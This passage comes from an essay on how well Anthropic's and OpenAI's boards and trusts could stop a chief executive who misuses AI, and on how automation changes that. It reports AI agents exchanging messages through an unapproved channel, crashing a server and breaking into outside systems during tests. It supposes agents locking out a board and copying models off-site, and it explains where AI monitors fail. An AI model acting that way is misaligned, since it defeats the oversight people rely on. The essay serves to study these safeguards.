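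If every seat is filled and each side votes together, the four Trust directors can outvote the other three and order the chief executive to stop. If he carries on, the same four can dismiss him. But if one of them thinks that the danger is exaggerated, or that dismissing a founder would wreck the company, and sides with the other three, the chief executive wins 4–3. The Trust can replace that director afterwards, but the trustees had already left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months when loops wrote about it.

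With one Trust seat empty, the vote is 3–3. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. So from May 2026 until at least early October, three Trust directors could have all opposed the chief executive on a question like this one and still lost. If the rule still applies after the listing, the same can happen whenever a Trust seat is empty.

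The tie-break would not apply to a vote to dismiss him, because he would plainly have a conflict of interest. A tied motion normally fails, though, so he would still keep his job. He would lose it only if he also had to sit out the vote, which would leave three directors for dismissal and two against.

Now suppose that all four seats are filled and the board does dismiss him. The founders have several possible responses:

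- They cannot remove the Trust's directors, but they elect the other three, so they could keep him on the board. Before the listing two of those three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, who also chairs the board.
- They could ask employees to join them in overruling the Trust, if Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly. OpenAI's staff took their chief executive's side within days in 2023.
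- They could go to court, since the Class F share lets them enforce the trust agreement, and argue that the trustees had failed to balance the interests they are supposed to balance.
- They could threaten to leave and take colleagues with them. This would cost them more than it would have cost Altman, because if five of the seven gave up their places in the founders' company, the Class F share would disappear after 90 days and the Trust would be left with the only guaranteed bloc on the board.

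All but the last depend on the founders acting together. If all seven are still in the founders' company, a chief executive needs three others to control the Class F vote, and he might well lose their support if he planned to hack competitors. The structure looks better against one rogue founder than against a united leadership. Four outside directors would find it much harder to resist a general scheme to favour the founders, or a gradual loosening of safety rules that all the founders thought reasonable.

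### The trustees themselves

The arrangement depends so much on the trustees that Frazier called it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also called it one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Frazier thought the founders' role in the selection could help preserve the company's mission, or could raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Both seem true, because people who share the founders' view of AI risk are more likely to care about the mission but less likely to suspect the founders of betraying it.

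Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still serving in October 2026, so the founders' original choices matter less than they did. The trustees now choose new trustees in consultation with the company, as Anthropic said when they added Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank. They also have to give advance notice to the board committee that handles nominations.

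Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq would normally require its members to be independent of management, but it exempts companies that a single party controls, and Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board. The Trust's power over the directors therefore legally allows one of the company's leaders to sit on the committee that hears first about new trustees. Advance notice gives the leadership a chance to object in private but not a veto, and there is no sign that anyone has used it to block a candidate.

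Turnover has been quick. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that the trustees had appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, an expert in law and international affairs, but he was not among the four trustees Lichtenberg named in October. Those were Shah, Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who had joined that month. The fifth seat was vacant. One-year terms make it easy to drop a trustee who does badly, but also one who makes trouble, and a trustee who leaves after a few months will hardly have learned how the company works.

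Critics also complain that the trustees and their directors know too little about AI risk. Mowshowitz wrote that the Trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post summarising criticisms of Anthropic, includes the charge that at least one Trust-appointed director had no visible focus on extreme risks. One reply is that trustees choose directors and don't inspect models. Running a central bank through the 2008 financial crisis, as Bernanke did, may be better preparation for dismissing a celebrated chief executive while markets fall than a career in machine learning.

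That reply works if someone else can tell the trustees when a model is dangerous or a leader is lying about it. None of the four trustees named in October became known for AI safety research. Of the original five, Paul Christiano had the strongest background in it, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

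## Whether directors and trustees can do what employees do

An engineer who refuses to work on a secret project may only delay it until somebody else takes over, but a board majority can dismiss the chief executive who ordered it. Directors also have a legal duty to object to misuse, whereas an employee who objects goes beyond the job and may risk losing valuable shares. Delaware's attorney general and Anthropic both base their public defences of these governance structures on such powers and duties.

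Perhaps the best argument for the boards, which doesn't seem to have appeared in print, is that the rules give them powers that don't depend on headcount. If AI systems did the research and Anthropic shrank to 50 people, a walkout would lose most of its force, but the Trust would still elect four of the seven directors. Directors can also organise more easily, because four of them can hold a vote by phone, whereas employees needed hundreds of signatures to frighten OpenAI's board in 2023.

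Critics answer that directors won't know when to vote. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how the part-time SSC learns about incidents and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. Directors notice much less than employees because they don't do routine work, such as opening a data file to fix a bug, during which an employee might come across a problem.

Directors come closer to matching employees at judging a problem once somebody has noticed it. Employees understand the details, but they can also get used to them. On June 27, a week before AI agents crashed an internal server, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in. They advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. A director hearing this for the first time might have been more alarmed, or might have deferred to the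 engineers.

Directors don't do the research themselves, so they can't stop it by refusing to work, as employees can. They can forbid it, but somebody else has to carry out their order, for example by cutting off the chief executive's access to the company's computers. This weakness is an inference rather than a published criticism. It matters little while a company has hundreds of engineers, some of whom would obey the board, but a lot if most of the engineers are AI systems that take instructions from the chief executive.

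California's attorney general would certainly listen to a member of the SSC who called. But directors owe their company a duty of confidentiality, and Kolter disclosed the committee's two delays only under oath. A director can also resign in protest, but at Anthropic the empty seat could turn a 4–3 majority into a tie.

### Reading 70,000 messages

The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of how much a director would have to read. Roughly 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through their unapproved channel. At ten seconds each, which is optimistic for a file, reading them all would take about 194 hours. A director who spent ten hours a month on this alone would need more than 19 months. The four members of the SSC could divide the work and finish in about five months, while twenty full-time engineers would need about ten hours.

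A director could read a random sample of the messages. If 1% of them were plainly suspicious, reading 300 would take 50 minutes and give the director a 95% chance of seeing at least one of those. If only seven of the 70,000 mattered, the chance would be 3%, and a leader with something to hide would try to keep the number that low. The director would also have to know that the messages existed, and even the leaders who handled the July outage did not know this.

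Employees, like directors, would struggle to keep up with automated research. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 AI researchers could write about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. That is roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 people could read if they did nothing else at work. Employees' advantage over directors would therefore shrink in a fully automated laboratory, mainly because employees would be less able to follow the work.

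Directors can have AI read the messages for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that this can work well but can also fail. Anthropic first used AI to search about 141,000 test transcripts for cases where its Claude models had got into real outside systems. It found three, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff came across that set in August while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. One person working full-time, at ten seconds per transcript, would have needed more than 12 years to review those 9.2 million.

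Anthropic was trying to find these incidents, whereas a chief executive who had built a secret loyalty into the company's models would be trying to hide it. The board's AI reader would normally be one of those models, running on the company's computers and searching an archive the company had put together. Lermen argues more generally that automated oversight needs a reliable automated overseer, and that nobody may know how to build one in time.

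Directors could get around part of this by running another developer's open model on computers that the board controls. They could test the model by planting a few fake incriminating messages and seeing whether it reports them. The open model would probably be weaker than the models it was checking, and somebody would still have to make sure that the archive was complete. This requires no new technology, but it does require people who work for the board. There is no public sign that either company's directors have tried it.

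### When the chief executive can ask AI instead

Chief executives can consult AI too, and Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, argue that this alone can weaken a board. They set up a mathematical model of a company with one chief executive, one director, and shareholders who choose how independent the director will be. It runs roughly like this:

1. The chief executive finds a problem, such as a deal to assess, and learns whether she can solve it. Nobody knows in advance how able she is.
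2. If she is stuck, she can ask the board, which gives better answers than AI does. But asking reveals that she was stuck, and a tough board will then replace her.
3. Alternatively, she can ask an AI system in private. The answer is less reliable, but the board never finds out that she needed help.

Let w be her bonus if the problem gets solved, B the value to her of keeping her job, and π the probability that the board is tough. The board solves the problem with probability 1 − η, and the AI with probability κ. She will ask the board only if

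(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ κw + B,

which rearranges to π ≤ (1 − η − κ)w/B. As the AI improves, κ rises and π has to fall. Shareholders who want her to keep talking to the board must therefore choose a friendlier one, which will keep some chief executives it ought to replace. With the values that Ferreira and Li use to draw their graphs, the best probability of a tough board falls from 50% to about 28% once AI can solve a fifth of the problems that defeat the chief executive. (Part of the fall comes from a smaller bonus.) These values are illustrations, not estimates.

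Giving the board AI too offsets this only if the AI improves the board's advice considerably more than it improves the chief executive's alternative. In the model, AI that helps the board find problems on its own makes no difference, because a chief executive with the right incentives already tells the board about them.

The model applies only loosely to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Foundation and the Trust aren't trying to maximise profit, so they could refuse to appoint friendlier directors. But by the same inequality, the chief executive would then stop asking for advice, and the board would know less. The model's chief executive is also hiding incompetence rather than a plot. Someone planning misuse would never have volunteered it, so the finding that a board gains nothing by investigating shouldn't carry over. Ferreira and Li also warn that their predictions may fail if the whole company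 adopts AI and not just its chief executive, as is the case here. The model still supports a fairly modest conclusion, that directors who hear things because their advice is useful will hear less when AI gives good advice too.

### Dismissing someone who runs the AI workforce

Automation would weaken the threat of mass resignation that made OpenAI's board back down in 2023. If AI systems did nine-tenths of the research, a board could dismiss a popular chief executive, lose most of the employees and still have a working laboratory the following week. A rival could not hire away the AI systems the way Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff, because the company would own them. Automation would therefore strengthen boards by reducing employees' leverage, though this is again an inference.

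But this works only if the AI systems obey the board. Suppose the directors vote to dismiss a chief executive who commands 10,000 AI agents and holds the master passwords. Within hours, he could have the agents lock everyone else out and copy the models to computers that the board doesn't control. In 2023 Altman and Brockman were reportedly phoning employees, who could have said no. A court would probably back a board that had followed the rules, but a ruling might take weeks, and an automated laboratory could do a lot of research in that time.

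Whether automation makes a chief executive easier or harder to remove seems to depend mainly on who can change the AI systems' permissions. Removal probably becomes easier if a change takes two people, one of whom answers to the board, and harder if the chief executive can make it alone. A half-automated company could be worse for oversight than either case, because it might rely on, say, 40 engineers to keep the AI systems running, and its leaders would have chosen which engineers to keep.

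The same kind of selection could affect Anthropic's employee votes. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. To use invented numbers, suppose that this requires two-thirds of the employees' votes, that each employee has one vote, and that people lose their votes when they leave. With 6,000 employees, the founders would have to persuade 4,000. If they first cut the workforce to 150, they would have to persuade only 100, all of whom they had chosen to keep. But if former employees keep their votes, the people who were laid off could block the founders. The rule for departing employees could therefore matter as much to the Trust as the size of the required majority.

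### What each remedy would restore

The ratings below are judgments rather than published findings, and they assume that the company's leaders don't sabotage the remedy.

| Remedy | Noticing | Judging | Refusing | Telling outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who work for the board or trust | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A director chosen by employees | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| A whistleblower channel to the board | No | No | No | Partly |
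| Embedded evaluators and outside auditors | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Audits for secret loyalties and shared access to models | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Models that refuse to help seize power | No | Partly | Yes | No |

Hiring dedicated staff looks like the cheapest big improvement. *Researchers United*, a commentary that a venture capitalist wrote for the think tank Brookings in early 2025, put pay packages for standout AI researchers at $5 million a year or more. Twenty such people would cost the OpenAI Foundation about $100 million a year, or 0.05% of a stake that *Not For Private Gain* values at close to $200 billion. The Foundation would have to employ them itself, since engineers on loan from the company would be thinking about going back to it.

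The Brookings commentary also suggested that employees press for an elected representative on the board, or for a works council, through which staff formally advise management. An elected director would hear things that other directors don't. But the commentary attributed employees' power to their scarcity (one technologist had told its author that perhaps 100 people in the world could make a state-of-the-art model) and predicted that this power would grow with the technology. Automation could prove that prediction wrong, and a director elected by 150 hand-picked employees might represent the leadership's views.

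A whistleblower channel has a similar limit, because employees can report only what they understand. It probably wouldn't have helped in May 2026, when the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' messages didn't understand them. The company could also let its AI systems alert the board directly. But if each of 10,000 agents raised one false alarm every 1,000 days, the board would receive ten a day, so it would need staff to review them too.

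Embedded evaluators come closest to replacing the employees who notice what is happening and tell others. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

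METR's reviews of Anthropic show what outsiders can establish with different amounts of access. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research was very low. Evaluators can find such gaps in an argument without working inside the company.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, examined whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Their best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable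 enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR published two more assessments on November 5, after receiving much greater access. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. In the second, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Greater access gave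 METR firmer grounds for its conclusions, but made them harder for others to check. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Directors and trustees could presumably read the unredacted versions if they asked.

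SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the company's employees, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The last objection seems the strongest where leaders are the problem, since a leader with something to hide could end the arrangement. The board could make this harder by requiring its own approval. METR's reviews have also mostly covered what models might do on their own and how fast research is going, not what executives might do with the models, although an evaluator with access to the training process could look for that too.

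To check leaders directly, Forethought proposes that companies audit their models, training data and training code for secret loyalties, and secure their systems against their own senior executives. It also proposes that they disclose how they use their computing power and give several independent groups access to their strongest models. A director with the computing records might spot the 1% that Davidson worried about. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures. But no leader acting alone can remove government oversight, and a leader who never sees a clear opportunity to seize power may never try.

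Once research is automated, the check that employees provide by refusing to do the work could be restored only by models that refuse. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with them, even if the request comes from Anthropic. In one respect this could be a stronger check than employees were, because thousands of copies would turn down the same order and none of them would own shares. But the copies would also share blind spots, so a leader who found a way to disguise the request from one copy could use it on all of them.

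Leaders also control how models are trained. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 covers its mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges in it that some specialised models don't fully fit. A leader planning misuse would presumably want one of these specialised models. Directors could require their own approval before anyone trains or runs an internal model without the refusals, and have the embedded evaluators test internal models for those refusals. A leader might break that rule in secret, but he would need people or AI systems willing to help, and the evaluators would have enough access to catch them.
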